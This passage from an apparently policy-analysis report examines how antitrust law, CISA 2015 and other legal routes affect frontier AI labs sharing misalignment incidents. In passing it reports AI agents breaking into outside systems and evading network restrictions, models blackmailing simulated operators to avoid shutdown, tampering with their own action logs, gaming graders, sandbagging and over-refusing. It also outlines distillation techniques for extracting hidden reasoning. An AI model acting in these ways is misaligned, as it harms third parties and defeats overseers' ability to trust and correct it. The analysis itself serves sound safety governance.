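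The break-in at Hugging Face would have been a good test of the Forum's information sharing. OpenAI staff had seen agents using an unauthorized message board weeks earlier. None of the titles on the September list refers to the incident, so it is not publicly known whether OpenAI warned the other members through the Forum before or after its public announcement. Anthropic searched its own test runs after that announcement, which suggests, but does not prove, that no private warning had prompted an earlier search.

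Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when information that a company volunteers to the government could become public. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, so he put this mildly, and he did not claim that the lack of guidance had stopped any particular exchange. Yet six companies with large legal departments had spent a year drafting an agreement, and their representative was still asking for more certainty fifteen months after they signed it.

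### Sharing against adversarial distillation

The Forum's best-documented use concerns a commercial threat as well as a safety risk. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on April 6 that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. According to The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), OpenAI confirmed its part in the effort, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

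Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is adversarial when an outsider uses it to copy a lab's model without permission, usually by sending the model huge numbers of questions and collecting the answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes several methods. The copier may write prompts that draw out reasoning the lab tries to hide, then train the student on it. The copier may also submit flawed reasoning for the teacher to correct, or ask the teacher to grade other models' work and explain the grades in detail.

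The Forum treats this as a safety problem because the student model can acquire the teacher model's abilities without its safeguards. A student that learns to write and run code may be useful for cyberattacks but have little of the training that made its teacher refuse to help with them. Meserole made the same argument to Congress, adding that anyone can misuse such a model once it is openly released.

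US officials have estimated that unauthorized distillation costs American labs billions of dollars in annual profit, according to an unnamed person cited in The Star. The labs fear that cheap imitations will undercut their prices and take their customers.

Detecting attempts to copy a model is a good subject for information sharing because individual queries look innocent. A student and someone trying to copy a model may both ask it to explain a proof. A copier who spreads queries across several labs may stay below each lab's threshold for suspicion, and the pattern may show only when the labs compare what they have seen. Such comparisons fit the Forum's category of threats, at least if a copier who breaks the terms of service counts as gaining unauthorized access.

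The exchange still carries real antitrust risk. To identify a copier, labs may need to compare suspicious accounts, which belong to customers. If the labs then agreed on which customers to cut off, a rejected company could accuse them of a boycott meant to protect their prices from a cheaper competitor. They can reduce the risk by sharing only technical signs of copying and letting each lab decide whom to block. The Forum evidently sees the problem too, since Meserole told Congress that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

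The labs went ahead without that guidance. In the distillation exchange, each participant gains directly from the others' information, and the wrongdoer is an outsider, so no lab has to admit a mistake. A lab that reports its own model's deception helps its rivals, gains nothing immediate and has to describe its own failure. The exchange therefore shows that the Forum can serve as a channel between close competitors, but it is weak evidence that they would use it to report misalignment incidents.

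### Companies outside the Forum

All six members are large American companies. xAI is not a member, nor are any startups or Chinese labs. A small company that rents the same faulty test environment as OpenAI would not receive a warning sent only to members.

The Forum says it began with the organizations at the frontier of AI development because they work most directly on the risks concerned. This was a sensible start, since people share secrets more readily in a small group they trust. The Forum always meant to expand beyond that group. In February 2026, it announced that it would pilot sharing with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still working on this. Its publications list to September 10 includes no mention of such a pilot.

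Wider access would also weaken the antitrust objection to groups that share information only among their members. The Forum has said it wants to distribute safety tools more widely and explore sharing with governments, but tools that arrive months later can't replace timely warnings.

A member also faces no publicly known penalty for staying silent. The Forum would probably reply that mandatory disclosure is a matter for incident reporting, in which it plays no part, and that companies share less when they fear punishment. That is plausible for small failures that a lab could easily hide. It is less convincing for the most serious incidents, which a lab has the most to lose by disclosing even though its silence would do the other labs the most harm. Even without penalties, the Forum could publish how many warnings each member sent in a year, so that a company that had sent none would have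 to explain why.

### The proposed standards body

In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three Forum members had been discussing a joint standards body even before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for labs to coordinate on testing and audits. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Business Today reported that Anthropic had proposed a limited antitrust waiver for such cooperation, and that OpenAI's Chris Lehane considered the waiver unnecessary.

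OpenAI and Anthropic were also negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's models. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes terms under which each company would have access to the other's commercial models, look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behavior, and keep none of the other's data. Unlike the Forum, the deal would let a lab discover a rival's problem without waiting for the rival to report it. But it would cover only models already on sale. The agent in the sample report was still in training, and its failure showed up in internal logs that a tester from another company would never see. The companies had not concluded the deal when the reports appeared.

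On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch their standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that they had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

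李's Chinese-language account of the same report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives more detail about the plan. The authority would support outside testing before release, accredit auditors, and work out how labs should carry out their existing promises. It would also write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. The working group had not settled whether the authority would test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI, the US government's AI testing body. The group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry feared that the standards would become a barrier to new competitors, and one person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organization would solve the problem.

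The reporting rules could fill the gap in the Forum's categories if they defined misalignment incidents and included near misses. Labs would then have a common format and less room to decide that an awkward incident did not count. It is unclear whether the reports would go to the authority, to governments or to other labs, and they would directly help engineers at rival labs only if those labs received them.

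The planners modeled the labs' authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. FINRA works under a federal statute and Securities and Exchange Commission supervision. Most brokers who deal with the public have to belong to it, and it can fine or expel them. The labs' authority would have no such backing, and the reports do not explain how it would enforce its rules.

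The lack of supervision could also create an antitrust problem. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the exchange had violated the Sherman Act by having its members cut off telephone lines to outside brokers without giving those brokers a hearing. The Court noted that no government agency could review the exchange's decision. A lab that lost customers because its rivals' authority refused to approve its model might make a similar complaint. The authority would be safer if it gave rejected companies a hearing.

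As of December 5, 2026, there were no reliable reports that the authority had begun work, although the companies still had time to meet their target. A separate accord with the White House was further along. On December 3, officials met with its signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. The controls are supposed to catch models that access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways, so they may reveal more misalignment incidents, including some at xAI. But none of the reported commitments requires a company to tell other labs what its controls detect.

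## How far the law explains the limited sharing

Sharing fields 5 to 7 of the sample report would probably survive a legal challenge in the United States or Europe. A lab's engineers might still never send them to a rival, because a lawyer unsure of the law can refuse permission or take so long to decide that the engineers give up. Some labs and outside lawyers argue that this happens often and that fear of antitrust law is a main reason labs share so little. The evidence suggests that the fear is real but mostly concerns joint action, such as a slowdown, and does little to explain why labs share so little about misalignment incidents.

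### The case that antitrust fear deters sharing

Anthropic asked regulators as early as 2023 for guidance on what safety coordination is allowed. In a more recent statement quoted by Felstead, the company wrote that clarity on antitrust "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards." These statements show that Anthropic was uncertain about the law, but they do not identify any exchange it gave up.

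Schnabel and Crane made a fuller case in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Just Security, August 2026). Whether an exchange is lawful depends heavily on its facts, so a lawyer has to study each exchange, and a busy researcher who expects a long review may not bother to ask. Startups can spare even less time for legal review. Schnabel and Crane report that employees of some leading developers often say off the record that in-house lawyers' antitrust concerns are a central reason labs do not cooperate more. They also quote the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted in a 2024 analysis that "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would allow little communication between ordinary employees of different labs.

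The off-the-record accounts are valuable because they come from inside the labs, but outsiders cannot check them. An engineer may also not know all of a lawyer's reasons. A lawyer worried mainly about trade secrets or a future lawsuit may cite antitrust instead because few engineers will dispute it.

Better evidence that such fear can stop lawful sharing comes from cybersecurity. In 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyberattacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies considered most of this sharing lawful and had no incentive to exaggerate the problem.

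The most specific evidence about AI labs comes from Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director. His request to Congress for guidance was mild, but in testimony that Just Security quotes, he also said that antitrust concerns had kept Forum members from discussing how to counter distillation and had made them "fairly conservative" even in discussing how to identify it. The distillation example is weaker evidence about misalignment incidents, because a warning about a faulty grader carries no risk of a joint decision to cut off customers.

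Schnabel and Crane acknowledge that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. They disclose that they developed a proposal for legislation on this subject through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of the CATS Act, a bill that would create an antitrust exemption for AI security risks. This gives them an interest in the question, because the bill would be less urgent if fear of antitrust law were a minor obstacle.

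### OpenAI's denial that it needs a waiver

In an essay of September 12, 2026, Amodei called on labs to slow the development of more capable models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company did not need "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work on safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, also saw no need for a waiver. He told reporters on September 15 that safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been under way for several weeks, and compared them with cooperation among airlines, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

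The two companies disagree less than these statements suggest, because they were largely discussing different conduct. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes Amodei's request for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes those conversations as discussions of joint limits on the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called only "some forms of coordination" on pace legally challenging. He also proposed measures that Anthropic could take alone, including giving outside evaluators employee-level access and letting them report incidents. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic can therefore be right that a joint slowdown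 needs a waiver even if OpenAI is right that ordinary safety talks do not. Neither position implies that a lab needs a waiver to tell a rival why its grader failed.

Both companies had reasons to say what they did. A waiver would protect Anthropic from lawsuits, and a joint slowdown would let it be cautious without losing ground to rivals. Critics suspect a further motive. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said it sounds like "moat digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*).

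Lehane's statement is weak evidence of what OpenAI's lawyers privately advised. OpenAI needed to show the public that it was acting on safety after the break-in at Hugging Face. Lehane had also just confirmed that the talks had been going on for weeks, so he could hardly add that they required a waiver OpenAI did not have. The talks themselves are better evidence, because the lawyers did not stop them.

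### Whether anyone has challenged safety sharing

No lawsuit or government investigation appears to target the sharing of safety incidents itself. The closest is *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed it in a federal court in California on September 18, 2026. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable, and they want treble damages and an injunction.

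The complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky, and OpenAI's decision to proceed without one as evidence of intent. They date the coordination from July, when the leading labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

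According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down for safety and that the companies have a right to ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. They object to competitors agreeing on a slowdown among themselves. That objection does not apply to a technical warning that leaves each lab free to choose its own response.

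The case could still make lawyers more cautious about incident sharing. The plaintiffs in *Buist* use Lehane's remark about weeks of safety talks to support a claim about a slowdown, and a future plaintiff could do the same with a file of exchanged incident reports. If two labs shared a warning in June and both delayed their launches in July, the warning would appear in the complaint even if each lab had decided alone. This risk is a good reason to record who made each decision and why, but a weaker reason not to share incidents, because the *Buist* plaintiffs built their case without any private document. The suit also did not end the labs' plans for a joint standards body, which The Information described in detail six days after the filing.

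Federal antitrust officials have added to the uncertainty without bringing a case. In April 2026, a reporter asked Assefi, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, about the labs' joint effort against distillation. He declined to address it but said his team discussed "every single day" how to balance a strong AI industry against unlawful information-sharing and collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*. His answer gives a lab's general counsel a reason to worry but doesn't help them decide what sharing to permit.

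The FTC has also opened an industry-wide inquiry that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, an official confirmed to Reuters on September 30. Axios described it as an inquiry into AI safety and reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. If so, neither Amodei's essay nor the talks that Lehane confirmed in September can have prompted it. The FTC enforces consumer-protection law as well as competition law, so a safety inquiry may not concern what labs tell one another. It could still discourage sharing, because a lab under investigation has to assume that the agency may ask for anything the lab writes about its own failures. An antitrust exemption would not remove that fear of liability.

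### The joint evaluation of 2025

Supporters of the antitrust explanation often cite the safety tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in the summer of 2025. Each lab applied its own internal tests to models the other had already released, and both turned off some external safeguards that would have interfered. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT‑4o, GPT‑4.1, o3 and o4‑mini. They published their results on August 27.

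Anthropic looked for misalignment, including flattery of users, self-preservation, sabotage and willingness to help with misuse. It found that o3 and o4‑mini behaved as well as its own models or better overall, while GPT‑4o and GPT‑4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, including some about biological weapons. Every model it studied sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator to avoid being shut down when the incentives were strong enough. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, but less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4‑mini. The Claude models also refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy, which kept their errors low but made them less useful.

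Two close competitors jointly produced these findings about misalignment, some of them embarrassing, and published them without a waiver. The agencies had withdrawn their guidelines on collaboration eight months earlier, so the labs lacked that reassurance too.

The test covered only released models, however. Felstead suggests that this was "potentially" because the labs feared regulatory scrutiny if they worked together on unreleased ones. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organization that wants the agencies to restore their safe harbors, then cited his suggestion as an example of the harm legal uncertainty does. Neither source quotes a participant who gave this reason, and neither lab appears to have given it publicly, so the explanation is still a guess, even though ICLE repeats it.

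Commercial secrecy explains the restriction at least as well. Access to an unreleased model would have shown each lab how strong its rival's next product was, which is both a trade secret and competitively sensitive information. The two companies were also in a commercial dispute at the time. WIRED reported on August 1, 2025, that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking terms that bar customers from using the model to build competing products. Anthropic promised to keep access open for safety evaluations. So the companies were able to separate safety work from commercial use by contract when they wanted to.

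The cross-testing agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating in September 2026 helps to distinguish the legal explanation from the commercial one. By then, OpenAI was publicly denying that safety cooperation needed a waiver, yet the reported terms again covered only models already on sale. If OpenAI believed what it said, fear of antitrust law cannot have been its main reason for the limit. Anthropic may have insisted on the limit for legal reasons, but both companies had an obvious commercial reason to want it.

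### The test incidents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 are a better test because they show what labs did after something went wrong. The table shows when each incident happened, when the lab noticed it, and when the public heard about it.

| Incident | When it happened | When the lab noticed | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents used a message board and reached the internet without permission | By late May | Late May, with another alert on June 27 | August |
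| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | July 19 to 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
| Anthropic models entered three outside organizations' systems during tests | From April | After OpenAI's announcement of July 21 | July 30 |
| An OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during training and queried an outside chatbot | September 20 | Within days | By September 25 |

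All three of Anthropic's cases involved Irregular's test environment. In one, a Claude model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. The earliest case went unnoticed for about three months. No legal reform would have produced an earlier warning, because Anthropic did not know it had anything to report. Once it searched, it found and published the cases within nine days. Amodei later wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, and that every frontier developer should act as if OpenAI's incident had happened to it.

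A private warning about the message board might have prompted Anthropic's search in June, but OpenAI had not yet recognized the danger, so its staff had no reason to ask a lawyer about sending one.

Irregular's position differed from the labs' because an evaluator can warn all its clients that one of its environments may be connected to the internet without mentioning any client's prices, launch dates or customers. Such a warning concerns the evaluator's own service and would carry almost no antitrust risk. The evaluator's contracts might still forbid it to name the lab that found the problem. It would therefore be useful to know when Irregular contacted its clients and what advice, if any, it received beforehand. A delay would suggest that confidentiality or concern about its own liability, rather than competition law, held it back.

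### Comparing the explanations

Antitrust fear does not seem to be the main reason labs share so little about their incidents. Publishing an incident carries little antitrust risk, yet labs withhold from the public many of the same details they withhold from each other. Antitrust can also hardly explain the limits that OpenAI placed on METR's investigation, because METR does not compete with OpenAI. Those limits are what one would expect from a company protecting its trade secrets.

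The timing of cooperation also counts against the antitrust explanation. The labs signed the Forum's sharing agreement three months after the agencies withdrew their guidelines, and they carried out the joint evaluation that summer. According to Lehane, the new safety talks began in the weeks before mid-September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. No change in antitrust law had made such talks legally safer. The most likely reason they began is that the labs now had more to gain from talking.

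ICLE fairly replies that the main harm from legal uncertainty is in the collaborations that companies narrow, delay or abandon, which leave no public trace. The exchanges that did take place may be the few valuable enough to justify a long legal review. This argument is most plausible for quick, informal contact. An engineer who wants to ask a counterpart at another lab one question about a grader will not wait a month for a lawyer's answer, and nobody will record that she gave up. The argument is much less plausible for a serious incident, because a lab with a large legal department can review a one-page warning in a day if its executives want to send it.

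Concern for reputation can encourage or discourage disclosure. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that rivals became more interested in a practice after several candidates cited it as their reason for turning those rivals down. A lab that competes on safety in this way has a reason to publicize its safeguards and sometimes to be candid about an incident, but it also has a reason to keep quiet about a failure that makes it look worse than its rivals. The material the Forum has chosen to publicize fits this, since it is mostly about outsiders attacking or copying models.

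Fear of liability probably matters most for written accounts of incidents with victims. OpenAI still released its technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face while, according to Axios, the FTC inquiry was under way. But the break-in was already public, so silence would have done little to protect OpenAI. A lab that says nothing about a near miss, by contrast, may avoid creating evidence for a later lawsuit.

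Several of these motives can lead to the same decision. The table shows how an outside researcher could separate them.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust fear | Labs tell the public and evaluators more than they tell rivals | See whether private warnings increase after an authority approves technical sharing |
| Commercial secrecy | Labs withhold technical causes from everyone | Offer a strict confidentiality agreement and see whether the details follow |
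| Fear of liability | Labs prefer phone calls to written reports | Protect reports from use in lawsuits and compare the number before and after |
| Reputation | Labs report attacks by outsiders more readily than their own mistakes | Let labs report anonymously |
| Failure to notice | A lab's own leaders do not know about the incident | Have outsiders search old test runs and compare what they find with internal reports |

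None of these tests would fully separate the effect of the law from other causes. For example, an anonymous report also carries less risk of liability, and a lab that has just had a serious incident may share more for reasons unrelated to a change in the rules. The tests also require a count of warnings, which the Forum has not published.

The labs could produce better evidence by recording every warning that an employee proposed to send to a rival, whether the lawyers approved it, why, and how long they took to decide. An independent reviewer could then publish the totals without revealing any incident. If the lawyers cited antitrust for most refusals, even when the warnings omitted costs, launch dates and customers' names, Schnabel and Crane would have the evidence their account now lacks. If employees had proposed hardly any warnings, the labs would need to look for the cause outside their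 legal departments.

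## Legal protection available without a new law

A lab that wants to send rivals the technical part of the sample report does not have to wait for Congress to pass a law. Miller argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer varying protection. They range from a policy statement that a lab can rely on at once to a presidential program that takes months to set up. A cybersecurity law offers some of the strongest protection, but only for incidents where the model's behavior counts as a cyber threat.

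### The 2014 statement on cybersecurity information

The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* of April 2014 was meant for companies whose lawyers had warned them against sharing. The agencies applied the rule of reason to a typical exchange. They considered its purpose, which is almost always to protect networks, and the information shared, which is usually very technical. A threat signature, for example, is a string of data that identifies a particular piece of malware, and it doesn't help anyone predict a competitor's prices. The agencies also asked whether the exchange would make it easier for companies to raise prices or to reduce output, quality or innovation, and thought this unlikely. They concluded that "properly designed" sharing should not raise antitrust concerns.

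The agencies relied heavily on a letter the Department sent in 2000 to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit serving energy companies. EPRI wanted its participants to exchange best practices and information about vulnerabilities, and eventually to discuss attacks as they happened. It promised that participants would not discuss equipment prices or recommend vendors. The Department had no objection as long as the companies kept to security and did not discuss prices, purchasing or future product innovation. It added that the exchange could help competition if it lowered security costs and customers benefited.

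Much of this reasoning applies to the sample report. Its purpose is protective, and its accounts of how the lab caught the agent and which monitor failed are as technical as a threat signature. But field 5 describes how the lab trains its own product, while a threat signature describes an outsider's malware. Because the product is unreleased, the report also comes close to the "future product innovation" that EPRI's participants had to avoid. The lab could reply that a faulty grader is hardly an innovation, but it would have a harder time defending sharing the capability scores.

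A lab can rely on the FTC and DOJ statement immediately, without filing anything. However, Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) pointed out that the statement provides neither liability protection nor a safe harbor. It gives the two agencies' view of a kind of exchange, and private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can disagree. A judge might still find it persuasive, according to an October 2026 analysis on Mondaq. The agencies have since withdrawn the 2000 collaboration guidelines and the 1996 health-care statements, which the statement cites, so it has lost some of its support.

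### When a misbehaving model is a cyber threat

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) allows a company to share a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure" with any other company for a cybersecurity purpose, without notifying anyone or waiting for approval. The company must secure the information against unauthorized access and remove personal details unrelated to the threat.

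In return, the exchange does not violate the antitrust laws, including state antitrust laws to the extent they are consistent with the federal ones. The Act also requires courts to promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator under its rules. Both protections bind private plaintiffs, which the 2014 statement could not do. If subscribers like those in *Buist* sued two labs merely for exchanging a qualifying warning, the court should dismiss the case early.

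The definitions in the U.S. Code do not mention AI, but they do not require a human attacker either. A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through a computer system that could lead to "an unauthorized effort to adversely impact" the security, confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or the data it holds. A cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify, among other things, a method of defeating a security control, a security vulnerability, or the harm an incident caused. A security vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software or a procedure that could help defeat a security control.

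A misalignment incident therefore qualifies if the model endangered the security of a system or its data. Dishonesty alone is not enough, so an incident in which a model only lied to its supervisor about having tested some code does not qualify. The table applies the definitions to several kinds of incident.

| Incident | Cyber threat? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into another company's servers | Yes | They gain access to a system without permission. |
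| An agent gets around network restrictions during training | Very probably | It defeats a security control. |
| An agent alters the record of its own actions | Probably | It damages the integrity of stored information. |
| An agent cheats on a test by using a file it was free to open | Probably not | It exploits the grader without breaching any security. |
| A model deliberately does badly on a capability test | Probably not | It misleads the evaluators but leaves their systems intact. |
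| A model flatters users or gives them false answers | No | The fault lies in what it tells people. |

The third row, the sample incident, depends on the word "unauthorized". The lab had given the agent the technical ability to edit the record, so a plaintiff could argue that the edit was authorized. The Supreme Court read a different statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in a similar way in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who searched a database in return for a bribe had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database for his work. But CISA 2015 refers to an unauthorized *effort* to do harm, and does not make access the test. An agent that hides a forbidden step is making such an effort even if it was able to edit the record. The lab has the better argument, though its case would be stronger if its instructions had expressly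 forbidden changes to the record.

### The sample report under CISA 2015

The failed safeguard (field 7) fits best. The monitor was a security control, and its reliance on a record the agent could change was a vulnerability. The lab could share this vulnerability even if no agent had exploited it. The description of the act (field 1) identifies the threat. Comparing the record with a separate log (field 6) and protecting the record (part of field 8) are defensive measures, a term that covers techniques for detecting, preventing or mitigating a threat or vulnerability.

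The suspected cause in field 5 is the most useful part of the report to another lab and the hardest to classify. It may not qualify as an indicator, which has to be *necessary* to describe or identify a threat or vulnerability, because a rival can protect its records without knowing how the first lab's agent learned to tamper with records. The lab could answer that the grader's fault is the vulnerability, because a rival that uses a similar grader may be training its next agent to defeat its monitor. The Act's definition also includes "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", provided no other law prohibits its disclosure. The argument is reasonable, but a lawyer who wanted certainty would not rely on it alone to protect the whole exchange.

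The vendor's name (field 4) qualifies if the vulnerability is in the vendor's environment. The training stage and the capability scores (fields 2 and 3) probably don't qualify, since a rival can identify the weakness without them. The remaining details are clearly outside the Act, which under its limits in the U.S. Code does not permit companies to exchange price or cost information, customer lists or information about future competitive planning. It does not permit boycotts either, so the labs could warn one another about the vendor but could not agree to stop using it.

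The antitrust exemption also covers "assistance" in preventing, investigating or mitigating a threat, so an engineer at the second lab could call the first lab to ask how the protected record works. Labs might otherwise avoid such a conversation. The bar on lawsuits, however, mentions only indicators and defensive measures. If the first lab's engineer revealed a vendor's secret while giving advice, the vendor might still be able to sue.

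CISA 2015 does less about confidentiality in general. It leaves contracts and trade-secret rights in place but doesn't specify how they fit with its bar on lawsuits, so a careful lab would still get a vendor's consent before sending anything their contract protects. The Act does help a lab control its own information, because a recipient must obey any lawful restriction the sender places on an indicator. A handling label such as "amber" would therefore have some legal force even without a contract, and a recipient that ignored it could lose its own protection.

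Receiving a warning under CISA 2015 does not give a lab a legal duty to act on it or to warn others, so labs have less reason to avoid warnings out of fear that a plaintiff will later ask why they did nothing. But the Act protects only the sharing of warnings, and a lab can still be liable for the incident itself. If a lab's agent damaged a company's servers, the company could still sue, and nothing in the Act clearly stops it from using the warning as evidence that the lab knew of the danger.

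Existing law gives a lab good protection for sharing a misalignment incident in which its agents break into a system, but the victim will probably make that incident public anyway. The lab gets little or no protection for sharing that a model quietly deceived its evaluators, which other labs may have no other way to learn about.

### The renewal of CISA 2015

Congress originally set the Act to expire after ten years, on September 30, 2025. It lapsed briefly during that autumn's government shutdown (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*), and Congress has since kept it in force with short extensions. The latest, in a stopgap funding bill, runs to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

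Section 1706 of the House's annual defense bill would renew the Act through 2035. Riley reports in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* that the House passed the bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. The Senate had not begun debating its own version, because a vote to start debate failed 50–46 on July 14. Thirty-five business associations asked the negotiators on November 1 to keep the renewal in the final text. MeriTalk reports that Section 1706 would also define AI and address its use for cybersecurity. Those changes seem to concern AI as a tool for defenders, and nothing in MeriTalk's account suggests they would settle whether a misaligned model is a threat.

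Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the defense bill's future as uncertain, with little time left before the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the bill on December 1. On December 5, Representative Joe Courtney predicted that Congress would extend stopgap funding into March, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. Another stopgap could also briefly extend CISA 2015, as the last one did, but Courtney was talking about defense spending, and the law's renewal is not automatic.

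As of December 5, 2026, the Act was in force but due to expire in six days. If it lapses, it will continue to protect warnings that labs sent before the deadline, because Congress preserved its effect for earlier actions. New warnings would have only the protection of ordinary antitrust law. A lab that relies on the Act should check that it is still in force before each exchange and have ready a confidentiality agreement that does not depend on it.

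### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

The labs could also treat incident sharing as joint research. Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 because it feared that antitrust law was discouraging American companies from doing research together. It later extended the act to joint production and to organizations that set standards. The act's definition of a joint venture includes collecting, exchanging and analyzing research information, so the participants do not need to set up a company or a laboratory.

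Under the Act, a court must judge such a venture by the rule of reason. This adds little for incident sharing, because courts already judge a pure exchange of information that way. The limit on damages is more useful. If the members notify the government, a plaintiff who wins can recover only its actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. If a jury found that the exchange had cost customers $50 million, the labs would owe $50 million in damages instead of $150 million. The limit also applies to similar claims under state law. A defendant can recover its legal fees if the claim was frivolous or brought in bad faith.

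To qualify, the venture's members must notify the Department of Justice and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The notification must name the participants and describe the venture's nature and objectives. One of the agencies then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, normally within 30 days. The venture needs no approval, and the notice does not have to describe any incident.

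A standing program to collect and study training failures would probably qualify, but a single email containing the sample report would not, because the two labs would have no venture. The limit on damages covers only conduct within the scope of the notification, so the members should explicitly mention deception, evasion of safeguards and near misses. If the notification referred only to "AI security", it might be unclear whether it covered a faulty grader. The Frontier Model Forum's categories have the same problem.

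The Act excludes exchanges about costs, prices, sales and marketing unless the venture reasonably requires them. This is slightly more flexible than CISA 2015. Members comparing repairs might be able to justify sharing the approximate computing cost of a repair, but they could not justify sharing launch dates or customers' names.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (October 2026) accurately calls the protection "partial", because the labs could still lose a lawsuit and pay damages, and the Act does not cover trade secrets or contracts. But it discusses agreements to slow development, which need much more protection than a technical warning does. For a program limited to technical failures, the Act removes two-thirds of a fairly small risk in exchange for a short filing, and it does not expire in mid-December.

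### Asking the agencies in advance

A company that is unsure about a plan can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter. The company describes the proposed conduct in writing and supplies the relevant documents, and the Antitrust Division replies by stating whether it currently intends to challenge the conduct. The EPRI letter of 2000 came from this process, as did letters in 1998 that allowed companies to exchange ways to fix the Year 2000 computer bug. In one of the 1998 letters, the Department warned that it would be concerned if companies used the program as a cover for exchanging prices or agreeing not to deal with certain suppliers.

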